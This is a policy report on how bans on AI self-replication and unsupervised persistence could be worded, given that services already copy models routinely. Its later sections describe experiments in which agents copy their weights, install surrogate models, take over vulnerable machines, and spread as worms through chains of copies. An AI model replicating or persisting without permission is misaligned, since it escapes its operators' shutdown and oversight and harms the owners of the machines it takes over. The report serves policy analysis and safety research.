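# What a ban on AI self-replication and unsupervised persistence should cover when AI systems already run as many copies

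## What do proposed bans on AI self-replication say, and what is a copy of an AI system?

An AI system self-replicates when its own actions produce another running system that can do what the first one does. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have proposed banning this, usually alongside bans on AI systems that improve themselves or resist shutdown. They worry about losing control of AI systems. The person who runs an AI system can ordinarily stop it by ending a program or cutting the power to a machine, but that doesn't stop copies running on computers this person doesn't know about. A related worry is unsupervised persistence, where a system keeps running after its task or permission has ended and no responsible person is watching and able to stop it.

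Such a ban is hard to draft because AI services also run by copying. A company with a popular chatbot loads the same model onto many machines, opens a separate session for each conversation and keeps backups. Some of its products start further AI sessions by themselves to split up a job. A law with only the words "no AI system may copy itself" might forbid all of this, or it might miss even the cases people fear if "copy" or "itself" is read narrowly enough. The right reading depends on what an AI system consists of.

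### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI system is built on a file of numbers called weights, which developers produce by training. The weights define the model, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

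To use a model, someone has to load its weights from disk into a machine's memory and run a program that takes in text and does arithmetic with the weights to produce more text. An instance is one running session of the model, with its own task. Its context is everything it has to work from beyond the weights, such as its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. Because the weights stay the same from one session to the next, a single loaded set can serve many instances at once, and two instances may be doing unrelated work with no information passing between them.

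A model alone only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action. It passes the context to the model, which might produce a command to open a file. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the context and passes the updated context back to the model. This loop repeats until the task is done or some limit stops it. Many harnesses also save notes as a memory for later sessions. An agent is a model plus a harness, working toward a goal over many steps. A subagent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task. The operator is the person or organization that runs the system and is responsible for it.

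The ability to self-replicate depends on how these parts are combined. In a chat window without tools, a model can explain how to copy a file but can't copy one. If an operator runs the same weights in a harness with a command line, the password to a rented server and read access to the weights file, the resulting agent may well be able to set up a second copy of itself. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need access to its operator's file, because it can download the weights from the public internet. A legislator therefore often can't tell whether an AI can copy itself without knowing what its operator has connected it to.

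### Four senses of "copy"

The simplest kind of copy is a file containing a second set of the weights, such as a backup on another disk. A backup takes up storage but doesn't run, and it is gone once someone deletes it. A copied file can still lead to harm, because a thief who copies the weights can run them for as long as the hardware lasts.

A loaded model is a copy of the weights in a machine's working memory, together with a program ready to answer. Loading takes expensive chips and electricity, so these copies tend to leave traces, such as bills. Operators load and unload models all day as demand rises and falls.

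A copy can also be a running session, which starts with a single request to a model already in memory and ends when the conversation or task does. Sessions are by far the least resource-intensive and most numerous kind of copy. They also cause the most trouble for a literal ban. An agent that opens a new session of its own model to handle a subtask has, by its own actions, created another running system able to do what it does. That fits the definition of self-replication exactly, but almost nobody would call it dangerous when the operator set up the agent to do this and can end both sessions.

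The last sense of "copy" is a surrogate copy, a different model that an AI system installs elsewhere to carry on its task. Suppose an agent built on one company's model writes down its goal, notes, passwords and working methods, then starts a second company's model with all of this as the opening context. No copying has taken place under a definition tied to weights, yet the task continues with the same instructions and access even if the first company ends all its own sessions. Whether the surrogate is the "same" system is debatable, but a regulator would probably care more about whether the activity stops when the operator switches off the original.

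An operator might have three backups of a model's weights, 200 machines with the model loaded, and 40,000 open sessions, 50 of which have passed their notes to another company's model. The operator could correctly give any of these four numbers as the number of copies. A law that requires a permit or a record for each copy would mean something very different depending on which number the legislature had in mind.

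The word "itself" is also ambiguous. When demand rises in an ordinary service, scaling software written by the operator's engineers loads the model onto more machines, usually automatically. If the "AI system" in a statute is the model alone, the operator has made the copies. If it is the whole service, including the scaling software, the system copies itself every time traffic rises. Subagents are harder to exempt under the narrower reading, because the model's own output starts the new session.

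### What the proposals would prohibit

The oldest of the main wordings is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 11 March, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organizations presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Its more than 200 prominent signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, now weeks away. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Its signatories are 313 organizations and 908 individuals, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has published the same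 text with a New Orleans dateline of 26 to 28 January. None of the three documents is legally binding.

Legislators have mostly tried to ban superintelligence, which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most things. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the bill faces long odds because Republicans control Congress and have struggled to agree on much milder rules. Two weeks earlier, Perrigo (2026) had described a British bill with the same aim in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The newest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* by Hamza Chaudhry, came out on 4 December 2026.

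| Proposal | Date and status | Terms that bear on copying | What triggers the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | March 2024, scientists' statement | No ability to self-copy without "explicit human approval and assistance"; extends to new systems of similar or greater ability | An ability, where permission and human help are missing |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025, appeal to governments | Offered as an example: no systems capable of replicating themselves without explicit human authorization | An ability, where permission is missing |
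| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | March 2026, public declaration | Systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate" | A design, with or without permission |
| Sanders and Casar bill | September 2026, before the US Congress | No superintelligence; no system with any of six "precursor" traits | An ability |
| UK superintelligence bill | 2026, before the UK Parliament | No development of superintelligent AI | An ability |
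| Future of Life Institute proposal | December 2026, proposed US law | Independent safety tests before use; outright ban on the most dangerous systems | The danger a system poses; for the rest, a missing test |

The IDAIS wording is stricter than it looks because it requires human assistance as well as approval. A person who approves an agent's plan to launch five subagents and then leaves has given approval but not assistance. Taken literally, the scientists' red line prohibits this launch and any other copying that runs automatically under a standing permission. The Global Call doesn't require assistance, so it would allow the same launch if the approval was explicit enough, though what counts as approval is hard to define. The Global Call's organizers don't endorse any particular red line. They offer examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

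IDAIS also counts the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" as replication. Without this clause, a system that altered a few of its weights before copying them, or installed another capable model in its place, could arguably avoid counting as having copied itself. Applying the clause requires someone to measure how similar two systems' abilities are, and two models can be equally good at programming but differ widely at everything else. The clause also covers ordinary AI development, where engineers use current models to help build the next ones. That work is allowed only as long as people actually approve it and take part in it.

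Both documents focus on what a system is able to do. This was a choice, at least for IDAIS, whose red line on power seeking instead prohibits what a system does, namely to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A focus on ability makes some sense for replication, since penalizing the act is too late if the copies are already out of reach. It also puts the work on developers. The IDAIS signatories want them to demonstrate, by empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the line. For a general-purpose coding agent, it would be very hard to show that the model couldn't copy itself under any circumstances. It is more manageable to show that the agent, in a particular harness, can't start a copy until a person approves. The IDAIS text allows this narrower standard because it forbids the ability to copy *without* approval,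 so a reliable enough approval control would satisfy it.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes no exception for copying that people have approved. Its clause, under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", covers systems "designed so that they can self-replicate", which can be read in at least two ways. If "designed" refers to the developer's purpose, the clause misses a system that gained the ability as a side effect of being good at programming and server administration, which seems the likelier way for it to arise. If "designed" refers to the finished product, the clause could cover any coding agent with a command line and a downloadable model, as well as one that launches subagents with its operator's approval. Under either reading, safety researchers would breach the clause if they built a self-copying agent in a sealed test environment to find out whether it can be done. This ambiguity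 is acceptable in a statement of principle, but a court would have to choose one reading.

The Sanders-Casar bill would cover copying only if copying counts as a sign of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also qualifies. According to Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in a November 2026 opinion piece for Reason, it also lists six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. Schlangen names two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack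 into computers. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) adds that the sponsors treat a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The sponsors' summary gives subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities, but leaves open whether copying is one of the six characteristics.

If copying is on that list, the bill would be severely overbroad, with prison terms of up to 20 years attached. Schlangen's main complaint applies directly. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research, so by their own account the ban would cover products already on the market. Banning a "capacity to self-replicate" would also cover existing products, given what an ordinary agent can do with a command line and an open-weight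 model. If copying isn't on the list, the bill has a gap, because a model of middling ability that spreads from server to server is not superintelligent. Such a model might also fall outside the bill's pause on advanced AI, which, Stan reports, applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Once the pause ends, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, but the charter would only allow them to be in the business and would not authorize any particular copy.

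The British bill has a similar gap if its reach ends at superintelligence. A speech in its support, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The same fear drives the replication bans, but a system doesn't need to be very clever to end up under no one's command. Computer worms, simple programs that copy themselves across networks, have been spreading beyond their authors' control since the 1980s. The Future of Life Institute's proposal could in principle deal with such cases through its safety tests, provided that the tests check for self-copying and that somebody submits the system for testing.

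One US bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, names self-replication but bans nothing. According to the office of Representative Brad Sherman, it would set up a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to develop methods for monitoring AI systems for self-replication, self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation, and for preventing them. Developing these methods first may be sensible, since nobody can enforce a ban on something they can't detect. Other legislators have started with ways to shut AI systems down, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, which POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) covered in July.

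None of the six proposals in the table, as their backers describe them, turns on an act, such as an agent's placing a working copy on a computer whose owner never agreed to it. A ban of that kind would leave capable but well-contained systems alone, and prosecutors would have a specific event to prove. It would also bite only after the copy exists. Some middle way seems necessary, with a trigger narrower than bare ability and earlier than completed harm. Seven tests are the main candidates for supplying it:

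- Authorization: did someone entitled to permit the copy actually permit it?
- Control and shutdown: can a responsible person find and stop every running copy, modified versions included?
- Resource acquisition: does the system obtain computing power, money or accounts, and adjust to new circumstances, without human help?
- Persistence: does the system keep running after its task or permission has ended?
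- Delegation limits: how many subagents may one agent launch, and how many levels deep may the launching go?
- Functional equivalence: can the new system do what the old one did, whichever weights it runs on?
- Heritable variation: do the copies differ in ways that they pass on to the copies they make?

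## What copying does ordinary AI deployment already involve?

Most of the copying that a ban could reach is routine, and it starts before a company serves its first customer. To offer a model to the public, the company uses software to load the model's weights onto machines with GPUs, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. A serving copy is one loaded set of weights, ready to answer requests. Engineers also call it a replica or an instance, though "instance" can mean a single session.

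### Copies that answer requests

The largest models don't fit on one chip. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes loading DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion weights and 805 gigabytes of files. The software divided the weights among the four GPUs of one machine, which then work on each request together. Common loading programs took 45 to 67 seconds to do this, even with the files already in the machine's ordinary memory. Zhu and colleagues also copied the weights along a chain of machines, directly from the GPUs of one to the GPUs of the next, instead of loading each machine from the original files. This filled up to eight more machines in about a third of a second.

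An engineer usually starts the first serving copies by telling deployment software how many to run. The copies last until someone unloads them or the power fails, since working memory holds nothing without electricity. The operator can delete a serving copy in seconds by ending the program, and so can the cloud company if the operator rents its machines.

After launch, scaling software called an autoscaler takes over most of this work. When demand for a model rises, the scheduling software picks idle GPUs, starts the serving program on them and loads the weights (*PhOSv1*, 2026). Demand can grow more than tenfold within minutes (Singh, Chen and colleagues, *ElasticMoE*, 2025), which leaves little time for a person to approve each new copy.

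*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) gives the settings of a small service of this kind, which labels points of grammar in sentences. The service runs on one to eight rented machines, and its autoscaler aims for four simultaneous requests on each. The autoscaler waits 10 minutes after adding machines and 20 minutes after removing them. When the developers tried these rules on simulated traffic, the autoscaler raised the number of machines to five and later reduced it to one, within the limits a person had set.

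Serving copies that an autoscaler adds typically run for minutes or hours before it removes them. The operator can override the autoscaler at any time by lowering the maximum number of copies. Removal isn't always complete. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes a "warm-sleep" state, in which the software clears the weights from the GPUs but keeps the rest of the program's state so that the copy can answer again within seconds. A copy in this state isn't running, but it would be odd to call it deleted.

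Services also make copies to recover from failures. When a machine or program fails, monitoring software restarts it or prepares a replacement and loads the weights again. The number of serving copies stays the same, and the replacement runs for as long as the original would have. An engineer who ends a single serving program may therefore find a new one in its place a few minutes later, because the settings still specify the same number of copies. Stopping the service for good requires changing those settings. If an agent replaced its stopped copies in this way, it might appear to be resisting shutdown.

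Upgrades and resizing also briefly produce extra copies. In the system that Singh and colleagues built, a new serving process starts while the old one keeps answering requests. Once the new process is ready, the software redirects traffic to it and ends the old one. Users see no interruption, but two serving processes briefly exist where the operator wants one.

### Copies in storage

An operator with customers on several continents usually stores a copy of the model's weights in each region, so that new serving copies can load them from a nearby disk. Release software sends the weights to each region when a new version is ready. The files stay there for as long as the operator offers the model in that region, and the operator can delete them.

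A training run can last for weeks, so the training program regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and a crash then loses hours of work instead of all of it. Developers may have old checkpoints deleted automatically, but they often keep some for research. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit AI laboratory in Seattle, announced in August that its storage on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, was growing to nearly two petabytes. That would hold about 14,000 copies of a 140-gigabyte model, although Ai2 also keeps its datasets there. The word "copy" fits some checkpoints better than others, because one from the first day of training may barely produce a sentence, while one from the last day is almost the finished model.

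Backups protect against fire, mistakes and theft. A scheduled program writes them to a second site, usually at night, and the operator chooses how long to keep them, from weeks to years. Some operators lock their backups so that nobody, including administrators, can erase them before a set date. Otherwise, an intruder who stole an administrator's password could destroy everything. An operator with locked backups couldn't comply with a court order to delete every copy of a model immediately.

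Operators also keep versions of a model that no customer is using. The grammar service's developers loaded their model onto a separate staging system for the simulated traffic, and a test copy like this needs to exist only while the test runs. A rollback version is the previous release, kept for days or weeks in case the new one goes wrong. Engineers start test copies themselves or set up pipelines to do it, and they can delete test copies and rollback versions at any time. Deleting the rollback version is a safety risk, because the operator then has nothing to return to if the new model misbehaves.

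### Copies that the public downloads

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy. A downloaded file lasts as long as its new owner keeps it, and only that person can reliably delete it. The developer can take down the download page, which stops further downloads from that page but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

The largest family of open-weight models is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that Hugging Face counted fewer, 2.045 billion, on its own site this year. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains that Alibaba included other platforms, whereas Hugging Face's count covers seven months and leaves out sites such as China's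 ModelScope.

Neither figure is a number of copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that a download is any request to the server that holds the model's files. A test program that fetches the same model every night and deletes it in the morning adds 365 downloads a year. A company that downloads the model once and loads it onto a thousand machines adds one. The report warns of both overcounting and undercounting. Its own count of Qwen downloads, 942 million from late 2023 to March 2026, is lower partly because it follows only about 1,500 leading models from all developers.

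Most downloads are also of small models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report. A model with under a billion weights can't do much as an agent, so the billions of downloads are a poor measure of how many capable agents people could be running at home.

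Many users change the models they download. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, such as legal documents, and quantization stores the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 more appear each day. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn figures. Users also modify derived models, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. Alibaba cannot delete Qwen derivatives from the computers of the people who made or downloaded them.

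People don't always publish modified models by hand either. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software identifying itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, where each repository holds a model, a dataset or an application. The site gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year, so if September was an average month, agents created nearly 30,000 repositories that month.

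### Why it is hard to count the copies

A number of copies means little without a unit, as DeepSeek's own service shows. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, the company ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 226.75 machines and a peak of 278, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reposted the company's figures. Each machine had eight GPUs, so the peak was 2,224 GPUs. At night, DeepSeek moved some machines from the service to research and training.

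The company split the work of answering between two kinds of machine group, one that reads the user's text and one that writes the reply. A reading group has four machines and a writing group has 18, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Each group holds a full set of weights, so a single conversation passes through two serving copies. The total number of copies depends on the mix of groups. At the peak, 24 reading groups and 10 writing groups would occupy 276 of the 278 machines and make 34 serving copies, while 15 reading groups and 12 writing groups would occupy the same 276 machines and make 27.

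The number of sessions is far larger. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a reconstruction of DeepSeek's system on 12 machines with 96 GPUs in total. Each machine produced 22,300 output tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If each conversation gets 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, one writing machine can handle about 1,100 conversations at once. Ten writing groups, with 180 machines between them, could then handle about 200,000. This is a rough estimate, because DeepSeek used a different type of GPU and real conversations vary in length. But vLLM, a free serving software project, reports a similar rate of 2,200 tokens a second per GPU on newer hardware, or about 880 such conversations for every eight GPUs.

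On these assumptions, DeepSeek was running two models in 34 serving copies, with about 200,000 sessions. The number of serving copies depends on engineering choices unrelated to safety. The table shows how many serving copies 2,224 GPUs would hold in five arrangements that engineers have used or described. GPUs differ in memory, so no operator could use all five on the same chips.

| Arrangement | GPUs per serving copy | Serving copies on 2,224 GPUs |
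|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as Zhu and colleagues loaded it | 4 | 556 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in vLLM's default setup | 8 | 278 |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1, reading group | 32 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1, writing group | 144 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3, largest arrangement that Singh and colleagues mention | 320 | 6 |

A law that charged a fee for each serving copy, or capped the number of copies, would treat the top row more than 90 times as severely as the bottom row. It would also encourage operators to spread each copy over more GPUs, which would lower the count without making anyone safer.

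Operators also copy parts of models, which adds to the difficulty. DeepSeek's models consist largely of sections called experts, only a few of which work on any given token, and each reading group holds 32 extra copies of experts on top of the full set. *CoCoScale* (2026) proposes scaling a service by copying individual layers of a model instead of whole models. An operator who did this might answer twice as many requests without making a second complete copy.

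Whichever unit a legislator picks, software already starts most of the copies. Nobody seems to have published an overall count, but autoscalers, recovery programs, backup schedules and automated downloads work around the clock, unlike people. People set the rules beforehand, such as a maximum of eight machines or a backup every night. If a ban required a human decision for each copy, most large AI services would have to shut down or keep far more machines running than they need.

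A model's own output can start a subagent, but it has no influence on an ordinary autoscaler, which adds serving copies according to a fixed rule about demand. Some operators blur this distinction by letting agents manage servers. An agent with that job might start the same copies an autoscaler would, for the same reason, which makes the distinction a less convenient place for a ban to draw the line.

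### Nine illustrative cases

The following cases are invented, though several closely resemble things that happen every day. They differ in what starts the copy, where it ends up and who could stop it.

- The autoscaler: demand for a chatbot rises on a weekday morning, and the operator's scaling software adds 200 serving copies on machines that the operator controls. It removes them when demand falls.
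- The backup: a scheduled program stores a model's weights at a second site. Nothing runs there, and the operator holds the keys.
- The subagent team: an agent with a large programming job launches subagents, as its operator set it up to do, and the team has 20 members. All their sessions end with the task.
- The download: a user fetches an open-weight model and runs it on a computer at home. The developer doesn't know about this copy and couldn't stop it, but the user can switch it off.
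- The rented server: an agent has a budget for its task. Without going over it, the agent rents a server and installs an open model there to help with the work. Its operator approved the budget but never mentioned servers.
- The forgotten agent: an agent restarts itself every day to carry out a routine job. Its owner has lost track of it, and the bills are small enough for nobody to ask about them.
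- The trained successor: an agent trains a small model on its own outputs and deploys it to take over part of the work. The new model has its own weights, so the agent hasn't copied any file.
- The deliberate release: a person sets an agent loose with instructions to spread to as many machines as it can and to earn the money for them. A human being wanted every copy it makes.
- The escaped copy: a model uses its tools to move its weights, without permission, to a machine that its developer doesn't control.

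A workable ban has to allow the autoscaler, the backup, the subagent team and the download, and it has to cover the deliberate release and the escaped copy. People who agree on those cases could still disagree about the rented server, the forgotten agent and the trained successor. Counting copies doesn't help sort the cases, because the autoscaler makes 200 copies and is harmless, while the escaped copy is a single set of weights.

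## What have experiments counted as self-replication?

Experiments can show which of these things AI systems can already do. Since late 2024, several research teams have had AI agents produce working copies of themselves or of other models, and most of the teams called this self-replication. Critics have often replied that it was not. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word differently. One team counted a model answering requests on a new machine, while another counted a new agent program whose model was running elsewhere.

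For a ban, the five most important facts about each experiment are whether the copy had the same weights as the original, whether it could run without the original's help, whether it could copy itself again, whether somebody had told the original to copy itself, and whether the machines had real defences.

### Copying onto machines the agent could already use

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published the first widely discussed test in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models a harness with a command line and told them to replicate. A trial succeeded if the agent, without human help, created a second system that worked like the original, ran separately from it and kept running. One model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the other in 9.

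The copies had the same weights and ran by themselves. Critics objected that the researchers had supplied scripts, and that the rest was copying files, starting programs and checking for errors. Each model also had only ten trials, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 25% to 75%. But one critic who called the ability trivial still accepted that the models probably had it, and a trivial ability can still matter to a legislator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fudan's follow-up in March 2025 included a model with 32 billion weights that succeeded 70% of the time. That agent, too, had direct access to the machine it copied itself onto.

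In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead used a set of tests called RepliBench, which split self-replication into four parts: gaining resources such as computing power, obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy running on new machines, and persisting there for a long time. They tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly.

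Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, but each score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time would score above 50%. RepliBench also scored each part of the process separately, so high scores on the parts don't mean that an agent can do the whole job. An agent with an even chance at each of four stages would get through all four about 6% of the time.

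The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, drew a similar conclusion from these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly at the rest, and combining such abilities over long periods in real environments was "beyond current systems". This judgement quickly became dated. Air and colleagues note that AISI's own measure of replication ability had already risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and they published a test of the whole sequence three months after the report came out.

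AI companies now give replication tests less weight when deciding what to release. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

### Taking over a machine first

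Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, instructed an agent on one machine to take control of a second, deliberately vulnerable machine and get a model running there. No person stepped in once the agent had started. They counted a run as a success if the model on the second machine answered requests.

Many runs ended immediately because the model refused the task. The headline rates exclude these runs, which makes a large difference for some models.

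| Agent's model | Model it installed | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

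The lower figures are more useful for someone using an unmodified model, because refusals would get in their way. But anyone with an open-weight model can train the refusals away, so the higher figures seem closer to the truth for the deliberate release.

The success criterion affects the results even more than refusals do. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier version, got the model's weights onto the second machine in 86% of the runs it didn't refuse, and started the program to serve them in 70%. The copied model responded in only 16%. By a count of copied files, this agent would be a very capable replicator, but Air and colleagues rated it below Qwen3.5-122B.

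A copy that answers requests may still be unable to make another copy, so Air and colleagues tested this separately. They started the copied Qwen3.5-122B on a machine that an agent had set up and gave it a new target. Excluding refusals, this second generation succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%. The researchers' software usually launched each new generation. When the agents also had to launch the next generation themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

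The strongest result in the study is a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. The agent took over the second, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

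The chain satisfies the first three tests at once, since each copy had the original's weights, ran on its own machine and made another copy (except for the last, which the researchers stopped). But a single demonstration is little evidence of how often such a chain would succeed. The researchers had set up each machine so that the next target was available under a known name. On the open internet, an agent would have to find a vulnerable machine with enough GPU memory, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

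Whether Air and colleagues produced the first chain of copies also depends on the definition. They say that nobody had previously shown a copy repeating the process across several steps. But *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades models by levels of replication and persistence, credits the Fudan team with "chain replication to new instances". The two accounts are compatible if a chain has to move between machines by taking each one over, which the Fudan agents didn't have to do.

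### When the copy is a different model

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves in these tests because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on their own servers. Air and colleagues instead had them make a surrogate copy by installing Qwen3.5-122B from a file on the starting machine.

Models have quickly become better at this task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33%. Both companies have since released newer models, which would probably do better.

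If replication requires the same weights, Claude Opus 4.6 never replicated. Yet it was, by a clear margin, the most reliable of the tested systems at leaving a working AI on a machine it had taken over. Under a ban based only on weights, a less reliable Qwen agent would count as the greater concern.

The experiment measured only skill at installation, because the researchers chose the surrogate and put its files within reach. It didn't show that Claude would choose a surrogate for itself. A run also counted as a success as soon as Qwen answered, and nobody checked whether Qwen could carry on as well as Claude would have. Qwen's success rate of 19% suggests that it couldn't, and that a chain started by Claude would falter after the first step.

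Qwen3.5-122B may well be less capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so the IDAIS clause on new systems "of similar or greater abilities" might not cover the clearest experimental example of a surrogate copy.

Small models can install surrogates too. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether a model with 9 billion weights could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. The agent, a Qwen model, installed Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights (华尔街见闻, *Claude团队又搞事*, 2026). It succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The agent had to read error messages and work out which software each machine needed. Conventional computer worms handle this part of replication badly because their instructions are fixed.

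### When the model stays behind

An agent can also copy its harness without its model. The new copy then sends its prompts to a model on another machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that works this way on most of the machines it reaches. A team led from the University of Toronto built the worm around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU.

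Researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it took over 23.1 machines and started a new copy of its agent on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations, and at most seven. The researchers counted a machine only after checking it directly for a running agent. They didn't rely on the agents' own logs because the worm could change its code after taking over a machine.

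Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a GPU. The worm is designed to install the model on machines like these, so that agents on weaker machines can send their questions there. In the 15 main runs, however, every agent used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, because they had too few chips to do otherwise. The worm therefore copied its agent program across the network but did not copy the model. Switching off the shared pool would have immediately stopped all the copies from reasoning.

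Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, with real GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the agent installed the model, got it running and launched a new copy of the worm. Together, the two sets of results are convincing evidence that the full process would work in such a network, although the main runs may overstate how quickly the worm would spread.

At first the agents often failed to install their own software on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the code, installed what it needed and started the new agent. With these tools, the worm copied itself onto 88% of the machines it had taken over. In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark points out the ready-made tools and estimates the chance of completing a whole attack at about 37%. The worm could reach more than 37% of the network because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier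 copies had failed.

The result still matters despite the tools, because the agent had to handle cases in which the automatic installation failed, and a person who wanted to release a worm could write similar tools. The tools are a bigger limitation if the concern is an agent that escapes on its own initiative, since nobody would have supplied them.

### The Anthropic test and its critics

Zhou and Freeman's largest experiment, published on 12 October 2026, combined a surrogate with a model that stayed behind. They connected eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to each and get a model working there. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to the Chinese financial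 news site Wallstreetcn, seven in the fifth.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it directed the spread from a separate server. GLM-5.2 never left that server, and the model it spread was a different and much weaker one, with 8 billion weights. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to switch off, but the server in their experiment was such a point.

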